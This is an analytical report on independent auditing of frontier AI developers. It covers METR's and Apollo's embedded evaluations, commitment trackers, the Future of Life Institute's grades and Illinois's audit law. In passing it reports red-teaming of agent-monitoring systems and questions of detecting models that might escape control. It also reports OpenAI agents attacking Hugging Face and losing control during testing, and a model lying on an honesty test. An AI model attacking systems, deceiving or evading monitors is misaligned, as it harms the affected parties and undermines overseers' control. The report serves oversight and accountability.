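The third claim relies heavily on the fourth. If a model made ten attempts and the company's monitoring detected only one attempt in twenty, there would be a 60% chance that the company saw none of them. An evaluator therefore has to test the monitoring before accepting a clean record as good news.

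Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for this approach. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks that good standards will develop only if the evidence is public, so that people don't have to rely on an evaluator's private judgment. Apollo's four claims are an attempt to supply some of the missing structure, but they don't solve the measurement problem, because researchers can still disagree about what counts as a demanding test.

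On November 16, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining these four claims. For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them.

The pilot appears to be under way. Apollo's announcement described work still to come and gave no results, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that there were already restrictions. Even if work began on the day of the announcement, the four-month pilot would run until mid-March 2027. So far, the pilot is evidence about the terms OpenAI will accept, but not about whether its models are safe.

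Apollo plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had ignored a warning during training, for example, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

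Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. EconoTimes reported that the pilot's limits might prevent Apollo from establishing whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the company's safeguards would detect it. In that case, Apollo could at least tell the public why it had no answer.

OpenAI signed agreements with three other organizations for the same program. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer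 to consulting than auditing.

Outsiders had already worked at developers on narrower tasks. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood later did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

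### AVERI's four levels of assurance

AVERI founder Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock and colleagues' three levels describe access instead, and an auditor with excellent access may still do a poor job.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, roughly like the best outside assessments when the paper appeared in January 2026. At Level 2, auditors see more private information, examine the company more broadly and rely less on its own statements. Brundage and colleagues proposed Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At higher levels, auditors focus increasingly on detecting whether a developer is trying to deceive them. Level 4 requires continuous checks strong enough to support an international treaty.

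METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit best at Level 1, because they relied mainly on documents Anthropic supplied. The Hugging Face investigation is also closest to Level 1. Its transcripts were unusually revealing, but the investigators had only six days and a narrow range of dates to examine. METR's October assessment comes closer to Level 2, because it involved eleven weeks of work, interviews and several kinds of internal data. However, it covered only one main question, and METR could not check how Anthropic divided its computing power.

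Apollo's pilot could reach Level 2 if OpenAI provides enough access. Training-run assessments could too, particularly if evaluators combined data inspections with process reviews, but tests that the developer runs itself would reach at most Level 1. None of this work is close to Level 3. An auditor who has to detect deception needs a way to find records that the company did not offer, and METR and Apollo have mostly had to ask companies for such records.

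### Who controls the audit?

In an adversarial audit, the auditor looks for reasons a claim is false and can publish the result without the developer's consent. The recent audits have been more adversarial in how auditors tested claims than in how free they were to publish.

| Case | Who chose the question? | Who could end or restrict the work? | Who controlled the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic chose the claims; METR chose its objections | Anthropic, by withholding drafts or evidence | METR wrote it; in the November 2026 review, Anthropic could redact private information |
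| METR's October assessment of Anthropic | METR had a broad plan, but Anthropic dropped one part | Anthropic | METR wrote it; Anthropic could redact private information |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates; METR answered seven questions within them | OpenAI | METR wrote it; OpenAI could redact private information and suggested other edits |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo proposed the four claims; OpenAI set the access | OpenAI, at least by restricting access | Apollo will write it; OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm some staff statements |

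The table omits proposals for training-run assessments because Apollo has not said who would have the powers involved. Its suggested pilots would leave the developer in control of the data.

METR has been willing to look for faults. It said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments did not support its conclusion, and it broke into monitoring systems that both companies relied on. Anthropic gave METR much more access in August, even after METR's criticism in May, which suggests that the developers wanted more than praise.

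The developers kept most of the control over scope, though. Anthropic could remove the question about computing power, and OpenAI could exclude its own response from the incident investigation. An auditor may answer every question honestly and still give a favorable impression if the company chooses the questions. Listing what was left out helps readers notice this, and METR did so in both cases.

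In the arrangements since the summer, developers could not simply rewrite conclusions they disliked. But the right to remove private information still gives them considerable power when nearly all the evidence is private. The new rights to describe redactions let an auditor tell readers that something important is missing, though not what it is. This is an improvement on METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

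Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's role at Anthropic falls far short of independent oversight. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties.

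This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR disclosed many of the facts that Gyges uses against it, but disclosure doesn't remove the influence of friendships or of hoping to be invited back.

### What cooperation buys

METR and Apollo accept these limits because a developer can refuse them access. An organization that published everything it learned might never see private evidence again. It could then test only public models, such as the DeepSeek models METR tested.

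Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor inside a company would find eight of every ten false safety claims and an outside auditor would find two. The insider would expose more false claims if it could publish more than a quarter of those it found. It might also get the company to fix faults that the public never hears about. On these numbers, accepting some redactions is clearly worthwhile, but an insider who could publish only one finding in ten would tell the public less than an outsider with no agreement with the company.

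Outside investigators have gained more access in practice. At Anthropic, METR read drafts in October 2025, and a year later it spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff. At OpenAI, investigators got six days instead of the planned two because they explained what they still needed. Good relationships seem to have helped, and embarrassing incidents and the companies' public promises probably did too.

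METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the pilot assessment of four companies, says that METR's need for good relationships influenced how it designed the process. It offered the companies a "silent exit", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. This may persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public may never learn which companies withdrew after seeing what the assessment was likely to find. METR sent the participants the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made only minor edits after that. It had already removed some interesting supporting details, without mentioning each removal, because it judged that they did not affect its conclusions enough.

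An auditor can cooperate with a developer by keeping trade secrets confidential, but refuse to hide a change in scope, a withdrawal or a redaction that weakens its conclusions. Apollo has secured some rights to disclose these things at OpenAI, and METR has secured some at Anthropic. Such rights give the developer a reason to grant more access, because the auditor could publicly explain any restrictions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR still thought its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor can feel that pressure even if no company ever withdraws access, and only access that developers cannot withdraw would remove it.

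## Who checks whether developers keep their commitments?

Outsiders can check some commitments without relying on access that a developer could withdraw. Developers publish promises in their safety frameworks and make others to governments, then publish system cards describing what they did. Groups that track these promises keep a copy of every version, compare them with the company's conduct and publish the results. A developer can ignore a group's questions, but it can't prevent the comparison unless it withdraws documents that customers expect and laws increasingly require.

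Trackers are limited by how little information they can get. If a framework promises a test and the system card doesn't mention one, a tracker usually can't find out whether the test took place, whereas METR could ask Anthropic for the records.

### Keeping copies of the promises

Besides its audits, METR archives each version of developers' frameworks in *Published company policies*. Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Someone who read only the latest version would not know what Anthropic had dropped from earlier ones.

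In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR also compared the twelve safety frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting the model's files from theft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine specify when to test, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests.

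These counts show whether a document mentions a subject, but they don't measure how strong the promise is. Meta's framework says the company will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes procedures it "may utilize". The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes misaligned models and harmful manipulation, while the one from Cohere, a smaller developer, focuses on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

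The comparison also became outdated quickly. METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026.

Other promises are easier to check because they have a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that by February 10, 2025, they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, built a tracker just for this pledge. Nine days after the deadline, it announced through EIN Presswire (2025) that most of the companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had fallen short of some part of the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral, that made the pledge and have no published framework.

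### A promise with a number in it

xAI published a fuller framework in August 2025, and it contained an unusually clear rule. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI would not release it. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%.

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website tracking developers' safety practices, spotted the mismatch in xAI's own documents. Stein-Perlman told The Information that xAI was violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project writes that xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks this exception makes little sense because a model that acts on its own poses a greater risk of loss of control.

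Because the rule included a number, an outsider could detect the breach without access to xAI. Companies can avoid being caught this way by leaving numbers out of their promises or by making no promises. Trackers therefore risk discouraging the promises that are easiest to check.

The case also shows that some of this work has little support. AI Lab Watch's last major update was in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that uses some of its data.

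Gallagher describes a less certain case at Google. In February 2026 the company released an updated version of a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on, scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The dates and scores make that a reasonable guess, but no one outside Google can confirm it.

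### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

The most closely argued case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated it as the company's first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity, as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

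The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. The framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and the Midas Project argued that a "High" cybersecurity rating was enough to require them. If so, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

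OpenAI denied the violation, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

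Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company published the clarification with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand.

The other disagreement is about the model's long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's position looks weaker there. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also handled doubt inconsistently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out, but it did not assume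 the same about autonomy, which it could not measure well either.

No authority has publicly settled the dispute. In February the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Fortune (2026) returned to the question in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the disputed safeguards were meant to catch a model working against its developer's intentions. The attack makes OpenAI's narrow reading of the clause harder to defend as prudent, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, because the agents ran on experimental models.

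The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. In May, OpenAI had published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It has risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), Forlini reported that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that companies choose the rules themselves and need only follow them. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

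Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by searching the system cards. OpenAI may still have assigned tiers internally, and a court would have to decide whether the law required it to publish them.

At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The California Department of Justice, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. The state sued in November, but the cover of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Pho (2026) had reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack.

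The suit resembles a tracker's work in alleging that OpenAI misled the public by failing to follow its internal policies. But the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number no tracker could have worked out from system cards.

### Grading nine companies

A list of broken promises says little about a company that makes few promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals with this by grading companies against a fixed standard, whatever they have promised. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

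- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities and the use of outside testers.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how a company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
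- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers published rules for models, reports of incidents, voluntary pledges and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the evidence. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

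Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
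| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

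The letters follow the American grade-point scale, in which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Averaging Anthropic's six letters gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55,

which is 0.11 below the published 2.66. The likely reason is rounding. The institute seems to average the exact domain scores and then round each score down to a letter for display. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, but the table gives it a C+. If the institute also rounds the domain scores down, the letters will understate the total. The same thing happens to the other eight companies, whose published scores are all higher than the average of their letters.

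OpenAI's letter grade depends on rounding. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the table shows a drop from C+ last winter to C, but the institute gives it a C+ elsewhere in the same report. The lower grade in the table is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

The institute's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards. In the reviewers' judgment, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated. This finding doesn't depend on the institute's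 grades, because readers can check it by comparing the companies' old and new texts.

The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI led in risk assessment, but it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute urged it to assess such use before it begins. Evidence collection ended a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

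### How far to trust the grades

The grades depend partly on reviewers' judgment, and small differences in judgment can change a letter grade. If five reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain and one of them had given it a full letter more, its score in that domain would rise by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03, enough for a C+. The order of the leaders is much less sensitive, since OpenAI would have to gain more than two full letters in total across its six domain scores to catch Anthropic. Z.ai and Alibaba, at 0.88 and 0.87, are effectively tied.

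Some of the graders are also campaigners. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's defense over GPT-5.3-Codex earlier in the year.

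A severe panel would probably lower every developer's grades, so the F's are less informative than the ranking. The panel's concerns could still affect the ranking through the choice of domains. Existential safety, the domain closest to those concerns, makes up a sixth of the total. Without it, the published letter grades would average 2.80 for Anthropic, 2.26 for OpenAI, 2.14 for Google DeepMind and 1.26 for Meta, so the top four would stay in the same order.

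Two of the indicators seem to measure cooperation with the institute's aims more than safety. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. With equal weights, going from the lowest grade to the highest on both would add only about 0.14 to a company's overall score, which is less than the gap between any two of the top four companies.

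A bigger problem is that the Index can reward disclosure more than safety. The institute concedes that companies control most of the evidence, that it has to take their official reports as true, and that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering gives reviewers something to credit. Both are probably true, but the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

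Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. It argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but outsiders can learn little from an open model about how its maker assesses danger before release, and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a policy on that.

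### Keeping a promise by rewriting it

A company can promise to pause at a certain threshold, then delete the promise before any model reaches it. This violates no commitment, so a tracker that checks only for violations won't record it.

Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important for this reason. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. This document defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 the company rewrote it and removed the core commitment to pause. Gallagher concludes that auditing alone won't help, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably find it compliant.

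Gallagher quotes a defense by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky argued that the policy could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

If that is right, a promise that is too hard to keep can distort the measurements that are supposed to trigger it, and a weaker promise might produce more honest reports. METR's reviews give this some support, since Anthropic now publishes risk reports detailed enough for METR to criticize. But the rewriting also removed the commitment that would have been hardest for Anthropic to keep, which was outsiders' clearest test of whether the company meant what it said. A tracker can reasonably record both facts, but it needs to list changes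 to promises separately from breaches, as the Midas Project does on its Watchtower site.

### Has any company changed its conduct?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, after showing almost no interest at first. This shows that companies care about the grade, as the institute intends. In a summary of the Index, the institute says it aims to create reputational pressure to meet higher standards. But answering a survey changes what a company discloses, and xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not answer this one.

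Meta is a more likely example of a company responding to its grade. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. However, the institute notes that five companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so Meta may have been responding more to those deadlines than to its grade.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the honesty test, just under the limit that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken. The criticism might have persuaded xAI to take its limit seriously. It might equally have adjusted the model to pass one test, or the general-purpose model may simply lie less than the coding model did. In July 2026 the Index's reviewers still described xAI's thresholds as effectively non-binding.

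In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) linked the request to the Hugging Face attack. By then, the Midas Project had spent six months accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53, with no visible effect on the company's policy.

The threat of bad publicity did not stop four leading developers from weakening their pause pledges. They did so while METR was archiving the texts, the Midas Project was listing the changes and the Future of Life Institute was grading the results. Without these groups, the developers might have retreated faster or more quietly.

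OpenAI did keep one promise that was specific, had a deadline, and was made to a regulator who could take the company to court. When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave its nonprofit parent a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The website *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI on that agreement, judged that the company had met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

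## What do governments buy from outside organizations, and what do they require?

Governments create work for outside safety organizations by paying for tests and advice and by passing laws that make developers submit to outside scrutiny. So far they have done more buying than requiring. The European Union, Britain and the United States have all hired outsiders to build tests. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of developers, and its rule starts in 2028.

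### Europe's six contracts

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. In 2025 the Office sought contractors to help. The Commission's tender notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), divided the work into six lots, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued at €9,080,000 in total. The lot values below come from SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps organizations bid for public contracts.

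| Lot | Value | Contractors that have announced their part |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| Cyber offense | €2 million | – |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
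| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | – |

Loss of control is the lot closest to METR's and Apollo's work, but its winner appears not to have announced the award.

For each of the five risks, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce scenarios, thresholds and a risk model, which describes how an AI system could lead to harm. In a hypothetical example, a workshop concludes that untrained people who try to make a dangerous virus usually get stuck on one laboratory technique. The threshold would be the level of help with that technique the Office considers unacceptable, and a test would check whether a particular model gives that much.

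Contractors build new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme. They also write a standard procedure and report template, which should make it easier to compare models from different companies. On request, they attack models to find weaknesses, or they run uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. They brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

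FAR.AI Staff's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced the award of the first lot on February 2. SecureBio brings expertise in biological threats, and SaferAI, a Paris organization, in risk modeling. Three subcontractors provide threat modeling, weapons expertise and test engineering. SecureBio (2026) says it will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and build others to fill gaps. It will also measure how human experts perform so that the Office can compare models' scores with theirs.

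The contract runs for three years. If the award matched the €1.8 million value given in the tender, it pays €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 for each of the six organizations involved. A government contract of this size can support a team but probably not a whole organization. By comparison, METR's $71 million in commitments from 2026 is several times the value of the whole tender.

SamuelK had warned that such contracts usually go to the same consulting firms, which know how to handle the paperwork but lack expertise in the subject. Of the awards announced so far, the lot on weapons went to specialists in AI safety, and the sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers. Technopolis's technical partners include the Dutch research organization TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit and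 academics from Leiden and Oxford.

Donors cover some of the cost of work for the AI Office. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a $500,000 grant pays for the manipulation tests FAR.AI is developing for the Office. Another $200,000 pays for a six-month team at Apart Research, a nonprofit, to run manipulation tests for the same purpose. The $700,000 total is roughly half the value of the three-year manipulation lot. Founders Pledge says the nonprofits needed money quickly, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Those powers let the Office demand safer models, but it had not yet paid for all the tests it would need.

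### Britain and the United States as customers

The British AI Security Institute was an early Apollo customer and has bought much more since. Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract from October 2024 to run a fund for buying outside evaluations. The institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite".

In July 2025, the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), hired Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization, to work on models' hacking ability and autonomy. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the contract's value as £5 million, more than half the value of the EU's entire tender. DSIT chose from 18 bidders, 13 of them small or medium-sized organizations.

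In October 2025, DSIT awarded SaferAI a much smaller contract to review how the institute assesses risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) puts the price at £63,542.92 and reports that DSIT awarded the contract without competition, for technical reasons. The institute could build more tests by hiring more staff, but no number of its own staff could give it an independent opinion of its methods. Developers have the same problem with their own safety claims.

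DSIT also pays for general advice. Find a Tender, another procurement site, lists a £720,000 contract with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, to deliver the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. That contract went to a single supplier too, because British ministers had appointed Bengio directly.

Less is known about American purchases. SecureBio says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation hired it to develop biological tests before the EU did, but does not give the contract's value or date. Two governments therefore bought biological testing from the same small organization. This is efficient if the tests are good, but a mistake in SecureBio's methods could affect both sets of results.

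### Advice without a contract

Much of what outside organizations provide to governments is free. METR's president and Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, testified to the US Senate on September 30, 2026, to advise lawmakers. According to Apollo, Hobbhahn told senators that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. A member of Apollo's governance staff also led the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

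Apollo's Washington office does similar work, including on government purchasing. This could matter a good deal because a government can require outside testing of the AI systems it buys without passing a law.

Developers have trouble giving this kind of advice credibly. OpenAI or Anthropic can give a senator a better-informed answer than Apollo can about whether tests for deception still work on their own models, but their releases depend on those tests. Apollo also has an interest, since it wants governments and developers to use more outside evaluators.

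### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Starting January 1, 2028, the law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that trained a dangerous model with less computing could escape the rule, because the threshold is based on computing rather than the model's abilities.

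The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to hold a license, and they don't give the state a say in the choice. A nonprofit such as METR might qualify, and so might an accounting firm that had hired a few specialists.

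The law does not define "financial interest", which leaves some cases unclear. Apollo sells software for monitoring AI agents, so it is unclear whether it could audit a developer that was also a customer. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments but has used large amounts of free model access. Auditing standards are another difficulty. Accountants have had generations to agree on theirs, while AVERI, the institute that promotes AI audits, started work on standards only in 2026.

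The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protection of unreleased models, but mostly lets the developer decide how. A company could therefore follow a weak framework perfectly and get a good report.

The same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have grounds to examine a developer's safety claims as well as its paperwork. It is uncertain how far auditors will go, and a cautious firm might confirm that the required documents exist without checking the claims.

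Developers may also keep revising their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026. If it did that again in 2028, an annual auditor would have to work out which version applied to each decision.

The greatest strength of SB 315 is the access it gives auditors. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Apollo's access at OpenAI depends on an agreement, but a developer that withheld necessary material under SB 315 would break the law. The developer may still make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. It can also hire a different auditor the following year, which puts pressure on the current one that a legal right of access doesn't remove.

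The auditor's report must describe the developer's internal controls, any material departures from the law, the methods and evidence used, and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

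Illinois officials receive the redacted copy too, and the law guarantees them only a redacted one even if they request a copy. The law also exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some by other means.

A developer that breaks the law can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A published finding that a company had misled people about a catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine.

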